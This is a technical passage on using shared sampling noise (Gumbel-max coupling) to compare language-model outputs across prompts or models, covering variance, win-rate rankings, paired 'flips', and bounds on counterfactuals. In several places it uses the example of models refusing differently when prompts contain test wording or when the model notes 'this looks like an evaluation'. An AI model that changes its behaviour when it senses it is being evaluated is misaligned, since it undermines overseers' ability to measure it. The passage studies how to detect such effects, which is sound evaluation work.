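Proposition 2 covers questions with two possible one-token answers, both of which have positive probability under both models. If the sampler satisfies counterfactual stability, shared noise always gives a lower variance than independent noise. With two tokens, stability implies monotonicity, so both models are correct with probability min(p, p′), which is larger than the probability p × p′ under independent noise. If the models are correct 30% and 20% of the time, the covariance is 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14 and the variance falls from 0.37 to 0.09, the minimum found above.

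Proposition 3 allows any number of one-token answers, of which exactly one is correct, and assumes Gumbel-max sampling. It proves that shared noise lowers the variance if the two models' probabilities are similar enough, without saying how similar that is. The agreement formula given earlier shows that the condition is unnecessary. If the correct token has probabilities p and q, with both below 1, the formula implies that both runs pick it with probability at least

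pq/(p + q − pq),

which is larger than pq because p + q − pq is below 1. A similar argument applies when several tokens count as the behaviour, as long as the same ones count in both runs. Raising the Gumbel number of one of these tokens can only help the behaviour in both runs, and raising that of any other token can only hurt it, so the covariance cannot be negative. It can be very small, however, and none of this extends to longer answers.

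The experiments used three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 multiple-choice questions | The right letter from A to D |
| GSM8K | 1,319 school mathematics problems | The right final number |
| HumanEval | 164 programming problems | A program that passes the unit tests |

Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran each question ten times with different seeds, using Gumbel-max. For the MMLU questions on college computer science, they used the difference between two models over 1,000 samples as the reference value and measured how far estimates from smaller subsets were from it. For Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, reaching an average error of about 0.034 took 40% fewer samples with shared noise than with independent noise. For more similar models, it took up to 75% fewer. These reductions correspond to variances with shared noise of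 about 60% and 25% of those with independent noise.

Sharing noise also helped with similar models on GSM8K and HumanEval, such as the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a copy compressed to 8-bit numbers. Very different models, whose scores were uncorrelated, gained almost nothing. Among pairs of Qwen models, the saving was at least 10% for about 40% of pairs on MMLU, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. HumanEval's share may be low because it requires the longest answers of the three benchmarks and two runs diverge quickly after their first differing token, but the experiment did not test this.

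Zhang, Yue and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with three later versions produced by reinforcement learning, using open-ended answers of up to 768 tokens. They used 128 prompts with 16 draws each, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 10. When Gumbel noise was shared token by token, the standard error was 0.83 to 0.88 times that of independent sampling, which corresponds to 23–32% fewer draws for the same precision.

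A maximal coupling of whole answers did better. It reuses the original model's answer for the updated model with a probability that depends on how likely each model was to generate it. Otherwise, it samples a replacement from the answers that became more likely. The standard error fell to between 0.72 and 0.77 times its value under independent sampling, which means 40–49% fewer draws for the same precision. The evaluator needs the probability of each complete answer under both models, and may have to generate and discard many candidates before finding a replacement.

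Matching answers can also reduce the amount of scoring needed. If two answers are identical and must receive the same score, the difference in scores is zero and neither answer has to be scored. With token-level sharing, this removed only 2–7% of the scoring in the reinforcement-learning comparison. An evaluator comparing prompts can skip scoring identical answers only if the score depends on the answer alone, because a judge who also reads the prompt could score the same answer differently under A and B.

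### What carries over to prompts

The variance formula holds for any two conditions, and the results for one-token answers depend only on the two sets of token probabilities. They therefore apply to two prompts as well as to two models, provided the same tokens count as the behaviour under both prompts. Comparing prompts on a single model also avoids the problem that two models may divide text into different tokens.

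The size of the saving is uncertain. A short note such as "this is a test" might change the token probabilities less than compressing the model does, or it might change the first word of the answer. None of these experiments shows which is more common, and none includes agents. Wang describes fixing the seed as a brittle way to reduce noise that works only on exactly the same model. The savings for similar models show that his claim is too strong, but the results for dissimilar models support his concern. For a new pair of prompts, a saving of 75% is a best case, and there may be no saving.

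### Why win rates behave differently

Many evaluators show two answers to a person or a judge model and ask which is better, instead of scoring each answer separately. The win rate is the share of comparisons that one side wins. It depends on the joint distribution of the two answers, so sharing the noise can change both the win rate being estimated and the precision of the estimate.

In the worked example, suppose the behaviour is desirable and the judge prefers whichever answer shows it. With shared noise, condition A wins 15% of comparisons and B wins 5%. With independent noise, A wins 24% and B wins 14%. A's lead is 10 points in both cases, but the share of ties is 80% with shared noise and 62% with independent noise.

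Proposition 4 gives the formulas for two one-token answers, one of which the judge prefers. If model m gives the preferred answer with probability p, model m′ gives it with the higher probability p′, and the sampler satisfies counterfactual stability, then:

| | Shared noise | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| m wins | 0 | p(1 − p′) |
| m′ wins | p′ − p | p′(1 − p) |
| m′ wins minus m wins | p′ − p | p′ − p |

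With only two models, the better one leads under either design. With three or more, the ranking can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with two equally common prompts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, prompt 1 | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Preferred answer, prompt 2 | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Average win rate, independent noise | 15.45% | 15.68% | 16.23% |
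| Average win rate, shared noise | 5.25% | 2.25% | 3.00% |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last under independent noise, but model 1 ranks first and model 2 last under shared noise. These rankings are based on exact values, so more samples would not resolve the disagreement.

The disagreement comes from how the win rate treats ties. A model's win rate is (1 − tie rate + lead) / 2, so of two models with the same lead, the one with more ties ranks lower. Counting each tie as half a win removes the problem in this example. Models 1, 2 and 3 then score 50.4%, 49.6% and 50.0% under both designs, which ranks them in the same order as their average success rates of 70%, 69% and 69.5%.

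Half-wins do not solve the problem for every kind of judge. Zhang, Yue and colleagues describe three answers that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. If two models each give every answer a third of the time, each wins as often as it loses under independent noise. If a coupling always pairs the first model's answer with one it beats, the first model wins every comparison, and under the reverse coupling it loses every comparison. Each model's distribution of answers is the same in all three cases.

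### Are independent rankings confounded?

Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers to 500 questions from real chats, with ten seeds per question and ties allowed. Sharing the noise generally lowered the win rates, and the difference was statistically significant when the models were similar. For the 8-bit Llama model, sharing the noise raised ties by 24% against the original and by 11% and 15% against two 4-bit versions. This is consistent with their Proposition 5, which shows that for one-token answers, two models that are similar enough tie more often with shared Gumbel-max noise than with independent noise.

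The rankings changed mainly among close relatives:

| Family | Independent noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original and 8-bit version tied for 1st | Original 1st, 8-bit version 2nd |
| Qwen | Original and 8-bit version tied for 2nd | 8-bit version 2nd, original 3rd |
| Mistral | Original, 8-bit and 4-bit versions tied for 2nd | 8-bit and 4-bit versions tied for 2nd, original 4th |

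The paper concludes that a model's apparent advantage in existing evaluations may be "confounded by the randomness inherent to the generation process". The abstract in the conference proceedings omits this sentence.

Independent noise does not confound a comparison between models. A confounder affects both which model runs and how well it scores, which creates a misleading link between them, but independent noise is unrelated to the choice of model. It adds random variation to individual comparisons, which favours neither model and averages out over many samples. The rankings in the three-model example differ even with infinitely many samples, so variation that has not averaged out cannot explain the difference.

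With independent noise, the win rate is the chance that an answer from one model beats a separate answer from the other, which is what a user sees after asking each model once. With shared noise, it is the chance of winning when both models receive the same random numbers, which depends on the coupling. Shared noise does remove some wins that are due to luck. For example, two identical models that give the preferred answer half the time would each win 25% of comparisons with independent noise and none with shared noise. Someone who cares only about differences between the models may prefer a measure that excludes such wins, but including them does not make the independent win rate biased.

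The experiment also gives little reason to regard the shared-noise ranking as the true one. That ranking places the original above its 8-bit copy in the Llama family but below it in the other two families. One possible explanation is that shared noise gives an original model more ties, and so a lower average win rate, because it closely resembles each of its compressed copies. In the Mistral family, the original's average win rate fell by 1.6 points, while that of a much older version fell by 0.2. Publishing wins, losses and ties separately would let readers check this explanation.

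An evaluator who asks a judge to compare two prompts must also choose between shared and independent noise. The noise should be independent if the question is which answer a user would prefer after running each prompt once. To get the precision of shared noise, the evaluator can have the judge score each answer separately and compare the average scores, because sharing noise does not change either prompt's expected score.

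### Choosing a design with a pilot

If the behaviour is a single token, the evaluator doesn't need to sample. The network's probabilities give the exact rate under each condition, so the difference between them has no sampling noise for that task. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge that this would work in the setting of Proposition 2. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also recommends using next-token probabilities, and advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance. If the model reasons at length before a one-token verdict, the evaluator can sample the reasoning and then use the exact probabilities for the verdict, but this removes only the noise from sampling the verdict.

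Independent sampling is the better choice when the evaluator cannot control the noise, when one condition was already run without recording its noise, or when the covariance under shared noise is negative. It also lets the evaluator run one condition more often than the other, which helps if that condition is cheaper or more variable. For long answers under very different prompts, shared noise may reduce the variance too little to justify the work of matching it.

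In the remaining cases a small pilot can settle the question:

1. Choose tasks typical of the full evaluation and run several shared-noise pairs on each, with separate noise for each task.
2. Within each task, compute the variance of the differences, and average these over tasks. This estimates the noise variance under the shared design.
3. Within each task, add the variance of the scores under A to the variance under B, and average these sums. This estimates the noise variance under the independent design, so no second pilot is needed.
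4. Multiply the ratio of the two variances by the ratio of the costs per pair. If the result is below 1, shared noise is cheaper for the same precision.

In the worked example, the variance ratio is 0.51. If a server that keeps the noise matched costs a third more per run, the cost ratio is 1.33 and the product is 0.68, so shared noise still saves about a third of the cost for the same precision. This calculation applies to a fixed set of tasks. For conclusions about a wider population of tasks, the evaluator should put both variances into the formula with τ², because differences between tasks can outweigh the noise.

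The pilot can be small if the correlation is strong. With 100 pairs from a single task like the one in the worked example, the covariance estimate of 0.09 would have a standard error of about 0.02. A true saving of 5% would be hard to distinguish from zero, but a saving that small would make little difference.

The same variances determine how many pairs the main experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 7.85 × variance/0.10² pairs on one task, or roughly 290 with independent noise and 150 with shared noise. The evaluator should choose the design based on the variances and costs, without looking at which condition is ahead, and keep to it for the main experiment.

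## Reading individual pairs of outputs

An evaluator who runs both conditions with the same sampling noise can examine single episodes as well as the average effect. If the model refuses under A and agrees under B, the test wording seems to have caused the refusal. That conclusion is easier to defend when the first word of the answer changed from "Sorry" to "Sure" than when the outputs first differed in an unimportant word and the refusal came 300 tokens later. The evaluator therefore has to check how the two outputs diverged before using them as evidence about that episode.

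### Steps for reading a flip

1. Score every output separately, in shuffled order and without its prompt.
2. In each flip, find the first token at which the two outputs differ.
3. Compute both next-token distributions at that position.
4. Classify the flip by how much that first difference affects the behaviour.
5. Repeat with many noise draws, and report the share of flips in each direction.

Scoring should be blind because a scorer who knows which output followed the test wording may look harder for refusals there. The output itself can still reveal the condition, for example if the model writes "because this is a test", so the evaluator should record how often that happens. Random scoring errors also create false flips. If a scorer misjudges 5% of outputs, 9.5% of pairs with the same true behaviour but different texts will look like flips. Rechecking only the apparent flips would bias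 the flip rate downwards, because errors that hide real flips would remain.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* recommends scoring categories that are neither too coarse nor too fine. For refusals, a yes-or-no score doesn't capture partial help, while with 20 kinds of refusal, nearly every change of wording would count as a flip. The evaluator should choose the categories before reading any pairs.

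At the first differing token, the outputs so far are still identical, so the two distributions differ only because of the prompt. Here are two invented flips, in which only two tokens are possible at that position:

| | Token under A | Its probability, A → B | Token under B | Its probability, A → B | Draws in which the runs differ here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flip 1** | Sorry | 0.30 → 0.20 | Sure | 0.70 → 0.80 | 10% |
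| **Flip 2** | but | 0.52 → 0.50 | however | 0.48 → 0.50 | 2% |

Under Gumbel-max, the change of prompt must multiply the probability of B's token by a larger factor than that of A's token. If it doesn't, the evaluator should check for mismatched noise, truncation or numerical errors. A small shift, as in flip 2, doesn't indicate a fault. Small shifts have many chances to change a token in a long output, so many first differences will come from near-ties.

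To see how much the first difference matters, the evaluator can continue the text from that point. One version of the text ends in A's token and the other in B's. The evaluator continues each version many times under each prompt, with fresh noise, and counts refusals. The invented results might be:

| First difference | A's token, prompt A | A's token, prompt B | B's token, prompt A | B's token, prompt B |
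|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry / Sure | 97% | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| but / however | 31% | 20% | 30% | 21% |

In the first row, the token almost completely determines whether the model refuses, so the flip came from the prompt's effect on the probability of "Sorry". In the second row, the token hardly matters, and the prompt changes the refusal rate by about 10 points after either token. That flip arose later, through chance or through the prompt's effect on later tokens. With 200 continuations per cell, each rate has a standard error of at most 3.5 points.

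Many flips will fall between direct and accidental. For example, a model's reasoning might begin "This looks like an evaluation" under A only, and that sentence might raise the refusal rate from 10% to 60%. Reporting the four rates is then more informative than putting the flip in either category. The evaluator should choose the flips to examine at random, because the most striking pairs may be unusual.

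### How often independent pairs flip

Pairs with independent noise flip too, so a flip rate needs a baseline. If the behaviour has rates pA and pB on a task, independent noise gives

A only: pA(1 − pB), and B only: pB(1 − pA).

For rates of 30% under prompt A and 20% under prompt B, 24% of independent pairs are "A only" and 14% are "B only", so 38% flip. In the 1,000 shared-noise pairs from the previous section, 15% were "A only" and 5% were "B only".

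The baseline also matters for claims about the episodes that showed the behaviour. Half of the 300 refusals under A disappeared under B with the same noise. That alone is not strong evidence that the wording caused them, because even more would disappear with independent noise. The model refuses in only 20% of episodes under B, so 80% of the refusals under A would disappear. In a second, independent run of A, 70% would disappear even though the wording is the same.

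With several tasks, the evaluator should compute the baseline for each task and then average. Suppose the behaviour has rates of 60% and 40% on one task and never occurs on another. The average rates are again 30% and 20%, but independent pairs flip in 52% of cases on the first task and never on the second, which averages 26%. An evaluator who instead computed the baseline from the average rates would get 38%, and could wrongly think that shared noise had prevented flips.

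The evaluator can estimate the baseline without new runs by pairing each output under A with outputs under B from the same task but different noise draws.

### Flips in both directions

Flips in opposite directions cancel in the average effect, so many of them can accompany a small effect, or none.

One possible reason is that the prompt affects tasks differently. The test wording might make the model refuse more often when a request is dangerous and less often when it is harmless. Comparing refusal rates separately for each task would show this without pairing.

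Pairs can also flip, with one output refusing and the other not, because of drift, the divergence that follows an early difference despite the shared noise. Suppose the model refuses 30% of the time under both prompts, and in 80% of pairs the texts separate before the refusal is decided, after which the two runs behave independently. Then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 16.8% of pairs refuse only under the first prompt, and another 16.8% refuse only under the second. About a third of all pairs flip, although the prompt has no effect on the refusal rate.

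Subtracting the 5% of "B only" pairs from the 15% of "A only" pairs gives the average effect of the wording, 10 percentage points, which independent samples also provide. It does not show that the "B only" pairs were luck, or that the wording caused the behaviour in 10% of episodes.

To better estimate how much drift contributes, the evaluator can make a placebo edit, replacing an unimportant word in prompt A with a synonym and replaying the same noise. If 18% of those pairs flip, a flip rate of 20% between A and B is weak evidence that the test wording matters more than any other small edit.

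### A late flip in a story

The sea captain story from Chatzi and colleagues shows how drift can look like an effect of the edit. Their prompt allowed a happy or sad ending, and the original story, about Captain Lyra, ends sadly. In another replay, they changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence.

The second sentence was the same in both versions. The third began "After a lifetime of searching" in both, but the original continued with "Lyra" and the replay with "she". The stories differed from there on, and Maeve's ended with the return of her lost love.

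If the evaluator scored each story for a happy ending, this pair would count as a flip. Yet the first difference was a pronoun in place of a name, and the ending came several sentences later. The replay that changed "sea" to "blue" ended the same way, so the name may have had no special effect. To learn whether the model gives captains called Maeve happier endings, an evaluator would compare the rates of happy endings across many stories, which does not require pairs.

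### A bias audit of invented people

Chatzi and colleagues also used replay to look for bias in census-style records. They asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct three times each, with different seeds, for data on 50 fictional people. Each record listed age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education, in that order. The models did not always return 50 records. After removing Llama's records with zero income, the researchers had 114 from Llama and 158 from Ministral.

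They then changed the sex or race in each record and regenerated what followed using the saved noise. For sex, they measured two effects on income. To measure the total effect, they let every later attribute change, so a new sex could lead to a new occupation and, through it, a new income. To measure the direct effect, they kept the other attributes before income fixed and regenerated the record from income onwards.

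With Llama, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their records were changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs were changed to male. The total effect varied more between records than the direct effect did. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were equal.

To compare races, the researchers scored education from 1 (high school) to 5 (a doctorate or professional degree). With Ministral, average education rose when a record's race changed from American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander to any other race, and fell when it changed from Asian American to any other race. Changing Asian American records to Black or African American also moved occupations from science and technology towards the humanities.

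Pairing is needed to support the claim that most individual incomes would have stayed the same or moved in one direction. The researchers could have estimated the average changes in education and the shift in occupations without pairing, by changing the race, regenerating the records with fresh noise and comparing the results. They are right that the effect of sex cannot be determined from the original income distributions alone, but changing the sex and regenerating the records with fresh noise would have been enough to estimate the average effect.

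The audit reports neither a placebo edit nor a fresh-noise replay of the records, so it has no baseline for how often incomes change, and some of the individual changes may be drift. The opposite movements for men and women are better evidence of bias, because there is no reason to expect them from drift alone. Llama's 114 records are also not independent. The model wrote each list in one run, with the earlier people in its context, so the records come from only three independent runs.

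### Edited, steered and tuned models

Ravfogel and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and altered the model. They tested three kinds of change:

- **Knowledge editing** adjusts some of the model's weights to replace a fact. One edit to GPT2-XL moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
- **Steering** shifts the model's internal activations while it runs. One method targeted gender in GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, and another aimed to make Llama more truthful.
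- **Instruction tuning** trains a model further on examples of following instructions. They compared Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version.

For each comparison, they gave the original model the first five words of randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences and generated 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the sampling noise behind each continuation and replayed it with the altered model. Most of these sentences had nothing to do with the intended change, so a precise intervention should have left them nearly intact. The two knowledge edits came closest to this, with a normalised edit distance of 10–15%.

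The paper's appendix shows five randomly sampled pairs for each altered model. Four of the five continuations stayed the same after each knowledge edit, while all five changed after steering or instruction tuning. One change after the koala edit replaced "south-eastern Mexico" with "south-eastern Switzerland" in a description of a moth.

Unchanged continuations are informative only because the outputs are paired. Two independent continuations from the same unaltered model would rarely match for 25 tokens, so independent samples could not show that an edit had left a particular sentence unaffected.

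An evaluator can show that these methods have side effects without pairing outputs, by running both models on the same Wikipedia text and comparing their token probabilities at every position. This measures the change directly, whereas edit distance also includes drift. Ravfogel and colleagues report no edit distances for fresh noise, so it is unclear how much the shared noise kept the steered and tuned outputs similar.

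They also interpret one pair as a correction. The original Llama model described Ahmed Hosny as a weightlifter, and the tuned model described him as a squash player. A single pair cannot show whether tuning generally makes the model more accurate, because that depends on the error rates of the two models.

In a second experiment, they selected 75 GPT2-XL outputs that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre and replayed them after the Louvre edit. 54.6% of the replays placed the museum in Rome, while 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Strictly, calculating these shares requires pairing because they concern outputs that originally mentioned Paris. But if the original model nearly always placed the Louvre in Paris, fresh samples from the edited model would give similar figures. The 45.4% figure may overstate how often the edit failed, because three of the 13 prompts already contained the word "Paris",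 which a replay cannot remove.

Other details also changed: in one output, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in 1308, and in its replay, Pope Hadrian established it in 1108. The edit may have damaged unrelated knowledge, or the model may associate Rome with popes. The paper mentions both kinds of explanation, but this pair alone is not enough to distinguish them.

### Rewriting student essays

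The student-writing system in *Gumbel Machine* aims for a revision that earns a different score but still resembles the original. Its prompt contains the student's text, a marking guide and the target score. With β as the factor that scales the inferred noise, each step of the replay picks the token v with the largest value of

ℓ_v + βg_v,

where ℓ_v is the token's logit under the new prompt and g_v is its inferred noise. A larger β keeps the rewrite closer to the student's text, while a smaller one gives more weight to the new prompt.

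Dividing every sum by β leaves the winner unchanged, which is why scaling fresh noise by β is the same as sampling at temperature β. A token with probability p_v then wins with probability proportional to p_v^(1/β). For the three ratings under condition A, this gives:

| β | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

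Only β = 1 preserves the model's probabilities, but the main experiments use β = 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays. Even β = 1 would not preserve them exactly here, because the paper uses a shortcut to infer the noise and the model did not write the students' texts.

Scaling the noise can also prevent a replay from reproducing the original output under the original prompt. In the earlier example of inferred noise, the model had answered 2 under A, and the noise values for the three ratings were 0.032, 1.291 and 0.132. With β = 0.1, the sums under A become −0.690, −1.075 and −1.596, so the replay gives a 1 instead of a 2. Past the end of the student's text, the algorithm switches to fresh, unscaled noise, so a rewrite longer than that text becomes much more random from that point on.

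The paper tests the method on summaries by school students and essays by university students learning English. Similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance. Validity measures how well the target scores agree with scores from a judge model, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: validity | Essays: similarity | Essays: validity |
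|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model asked for minimal edits | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| Trained model without replayed noise | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Trained model with replayed noise | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Most of the gain in validity came from training on scored student writing. Replayed noise made the summaries slightly more similar with little loss of validity. It made the essays much more similar but reduced their validity by a third. Similarity also depended on having the student's text in the prompt. In a test on summaries with the untrained model and β = 1, it was 0.612 with the text and 0.331 without it.

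Four teachers each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries. They judged the Gumbel Machine version more similar to the original in 64 of the 200 comparisons and the minimal-edit version more similar in 39, with 97 ties. The minimal-edit model lacked the extra training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise. The teachers' judgments of usefulness did not differ significantly between the two versions.

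Similarity to a particular student's text can only be measured on pairs, but whether the rewrites reach their target scores could be checked from the rewrites alone.

### An agent that configures a network

Farzaneh and colleagues applied shared noise to the network-control agent described earlier, with Llama 3 8B-Instruct as the agent. They used GPT-4 to write 300 pairs of requests. The second request in each pair changed one or more settings, such as the number of users or the scheduler.

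Their replay lowered the average throughput error and also gave better estimates of how long throughput and delay stayed above set thresholds. For the share of time with throughput above 5 megabits per second, the replay was off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a fresh run with the new request. For the share of time with delays above 15 milliseconds, the errors were 5 points for the replay and 20 for the fresh run.

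These results depend on the pairing because the aim was to reconstruct what would have happened in a particular episode. An operator who only wants the typical throughput under a new request can run it several times with fresh noise. The errors are measured against the emulator's rerun with the same seed, which has its own synchronisation problem if the new request changes the number of users.

None of these studies compares a prompt with and without evaluation wording. Chupilkin and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* make that comparison but don't pair the answers. An evaluator who wants a shared-noise flip rate for words such as "this is a test" therefore has to measure both that rate and the independent and placebo baselines.

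## Checking how far the answer depends on the coupling

Whether an episode would have gone differently under the other prompt can depend on how the two runs share noise, so an evaluator should check how much the answer could vary before reporting it. The answer can range from "certainly" to "certainly not" in some cases and hardly change in others.

### Same probabilities, different answers

The behaviour in the earlier example occurs in 30% of episodes under A and 20% under B. If a single two-way choice decides whether it occurs, the probability that an episode showing it under A would not show it under B is 1/3 with Gumbel-max, 0.8 with independent noise, and 1 with the most opposed coupling, which produces the most flips. All three couplings reproduce both rates exactly.

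The range is even wider in the other direction, starting from an episode under B. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* gives a general example with one two-valued input and one two-valued output, and sorts the noise into four types, in which the output copies the input, reverses it, is always 1 or is always 0. In the running example, these types produce the behaviour under A only, under B only, under both prompts or under neither. With the most flips, their shares are 30%, 20%, 0% and 50%. A behaviour seen under B then always disappears under A, so the probability that it would be absent is 1. With the fewest flips, the shares are 10%, 0%, 20% and 70%, so the behaviour never disappears and the probability is 0. The same construction works whenever the observed outcome is at least as likely under the other prompt and its two probabilities sum to at most 1.

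There is a formula for the range. Let p_i be the probability under A of the outcome i that occurred, and q_j the probability under B of some outcome j. Then the probability that j would have occurred under B lies between

max(0, (p_i + q_j − 1)/p_i) and min(1, q_j/p_i).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds divided by p_i. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) derive equivalent limits for systems that move at random from state to state. The range is narrow when both outcomes are common. It runs from 94% to 100% if p_i is 0.9 and q_j is 0.95, but from 0% to 100% if both are 0.3. A particular 200-token answer usually has a tiny probability under either prompt, so the bounds barely narrow down which exact text would have replaced it. An evaluator will learn more by asking about a scored behaviour, such as refusal.

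### Three outcomes and counterfactual stability

With two outcomes, counterfactual stability selects the Gumbel-max answer of 1/3. With three it can leave nearly everything open, as an example from Lally and colleagues illustrates. Their example has abstract states, relabelled here as three kinds of answer:

| | Comply | Hedge | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability under A** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
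| **Probability under B** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The model hedged under A. It cannot hedge under B, so it would have either complied or refused, but the probabilities under A and B do not determine which. The model hedges in 40% of episodes under A. Under B, those episodes could all be the 40% in which it complies, or they could all be among the 60% in which it refuses. The probability of either outcome can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the coupling.

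Stability allows a hedge to become another answer if that answer's probability rose by a larger factor. The factor for hedging is 0, so a hedge can become either a refusal or compliance. Lally and colleagues apply the condition only to the outcome that occurred, where it rules out nothing, but applying it to the other episodes as well narrows the possibilities a little. Refusal has the largest factor, 2, so every refusal under A stays a refusal under B. The 40% of episodes that comply under B must therefore have complied or hedged under A. Only 30% complied under A, so at least a quarter of the hedges must become compliance.

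| Assumption or coupling | Hedge becomes compliance | Hedge becomes refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Stability for every outcome | 25–100% | 0–75% |
| Maximal coupling | 25% | 75% |
| Gumbel-max | 35% | 65% |
| Stability and Lally and colleagues' monotonicity | 40% | 60% |
| Inverse transform, order hedge-comply-refuse | 100% | 0% |

All the single couplings in the table satisfy stability for this pair of distributions, so an evaluator who says that the hedged episode "would probably have been a refusal" is relying on more than stability.

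The race between tokens explains the Gumbel-max figures. Suppose hedging won under A at time T, so neither rival had arrived by then. Prompt B speeds up compliance by a factor of 1.33 and refusal by a factor of 2, so under B compliance can't arrive before 0.75T and refusal can't arrive before 0.5T. This gives refusal a head start of 0.25T. Compliance wins only if refusal fails to arrive during the head start and then loses the rest of the race. The probability that both happen is 0.4 × e^(−0.6 × 0.25T). Averaging over T gives 0.4/1.15, or 35%.

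A fresh run under B would comply 40% of the time and refuse 60% of the time. Under Gumbel-max, then, the fact that the model hedged under A makes a refusal under B slightly more likely. Lally and colleagues find this unreasonable, because the model could have refused under A and did not. They add a condition called counterfactual monotonicity, which has two parts:

1. The outcome that occurred under A must be at least as likely in the replay under B as in a fresh run under B.
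2. An outcome that was possible under A but did not occur must be no more likely in the replay than in a fresh run.

In the example, the second part limits compliance to 40% and refusal to 60%. These are the exact values, because the two must sum to 100%. The hedge then gives no information about what would have happened under B. It is debatable whether that is an improvement. Compliance and refusal were equally likely under A and lost to hedging in the same way, but B helps refusal more, so one could also expect refusal to replace the hedge more often.

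Counterfactual monotonicity counts against Gumbel-max in that example, but it counts in favor of Gumbel-max in the earlier rating example, where the probabilities were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under A and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) under B. There Gumbel-max satisfies the condition and two other stable couplings do not. The maximal coupling turns 60% of the 1s into 3s, although a fresh run under B gives a 3 only 50% of the time. Inverse transform sampling with the order 1-2-3 turns every 2 into a 3.

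### When the outcomes have an order

Stability takes no account of whether one outcome is better than another. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, show why this can matter with a medical example:

| | Bad | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without treatment** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **With treatment** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone, and an untreated patient had the "better" outcome. Stability still allows a "bad" outcome for this patient under treatment, because treatment leaves the probability of "bad" unchanged and lowers that of "better". With Gumbel-max, the agreement formula implies that 6% of untreated patients with a "better" outcome would have had a "bad" one if treated.

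Haugh and Singal would exclude such cases with pathwise monotonicity, which requires that a better treatment never leads to a worse outcome for the same patient. In this example, that condition determines the whole table. Every "bad" outcome stays bad, a third of the "better" outcomes become "best", and the rest do not change.

Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, propose a similar condition, counterfactual ordering. The analyst first ranks the treatments and the outcomes. Suppose that moving to a higher treatment doesn't make any higher outcome less likely or any lower outcome more likely. The condition then requires that the move not lower the outcome in any individual case. Their motivating example comes from epidemiology, where researchers often assume that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the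 disease.

Vlontzos and colleagues state that counterfactual ordering implies stability, but their proof covers only changes to a lower outcome. The two conditions can conflict over changes to a higher outcome, so ordering is not simply a stricter version of stability. For example, four ratings might have probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) under A and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) under B. Inverse transform sampling in rating order never lowers a rating between A and B, so it satisfies ordering. But it turns every 2 into a 3, which violates stability because the probabilities of 2 and 3 are the same under A and B.

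They also leave open whether ordering is enough to determine counterfactuals with more than two outcomes. The three-rating example shows that it is not. Ordering requires that no rating falls from A to B, and three couplings meet this requirement but give different counterfactuals. A 2 under A becomes a 3 under B in 23% of cases with Gumbel-max, never with the maximal coupling, and always with inverse transform sampling in the order 1-2-3.

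Imposing an order can make a model's answers more sensible without making them better supported. On a German credit data set, Vlontzos and colleagues' unconstrained model implied that a better account status would have been less likely than a worse one to turn a bad credit risk into a good one. The constrained model implied the opposite, as the analysts expected, but they had built that expectation into the constraint.

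Assuming an order is often hard to defend for prompts. An evaluator would have to assume, for instance, that adding the words "this is a test" never stops the model from refusing. If adding them lowers the refusal rate on any task, the assumption is false for that task.

### Bounds over every possible mechanism

An evaluator who does not want to pick one coupling can search all of them. For a single choice, linear programming finds the smallest and largest value that each cell in the table of pairs can take. Stability and pathwise monotonicity are easy to add as constraints, because each sets certain cells to zero.

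Haugh and Singal extend this search to processes with many steps and hidden states. Their case study concerns a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for screening. A court wants to know the probability that she would have survived with regular screening. Their model has seven health states, and they compute the lowest and highest values of this probability across all mechanisms that fit the model.

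They apply the same model to two patient histories. In the first, the patient had one negative test, then no screening until she died. The probability that screening would have saved her is above 85% under every mechanism. The bounds on this probability differ by at most about 10 percentage points with no further assumption, about 5 with stability and about 1 with pathwise monotonicity. In the second, a late scan found invasive cancer and the patient died despite treatment. The lower bound is close to zero, and the bounds are wide unless the analyst adds an assumption.

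Gumbel-max is not the only stable mechanism, because if it were, the upper and lower bounds under stability would coincide, and they still differ by 5 points. Oberst and Sontag had left this question open.

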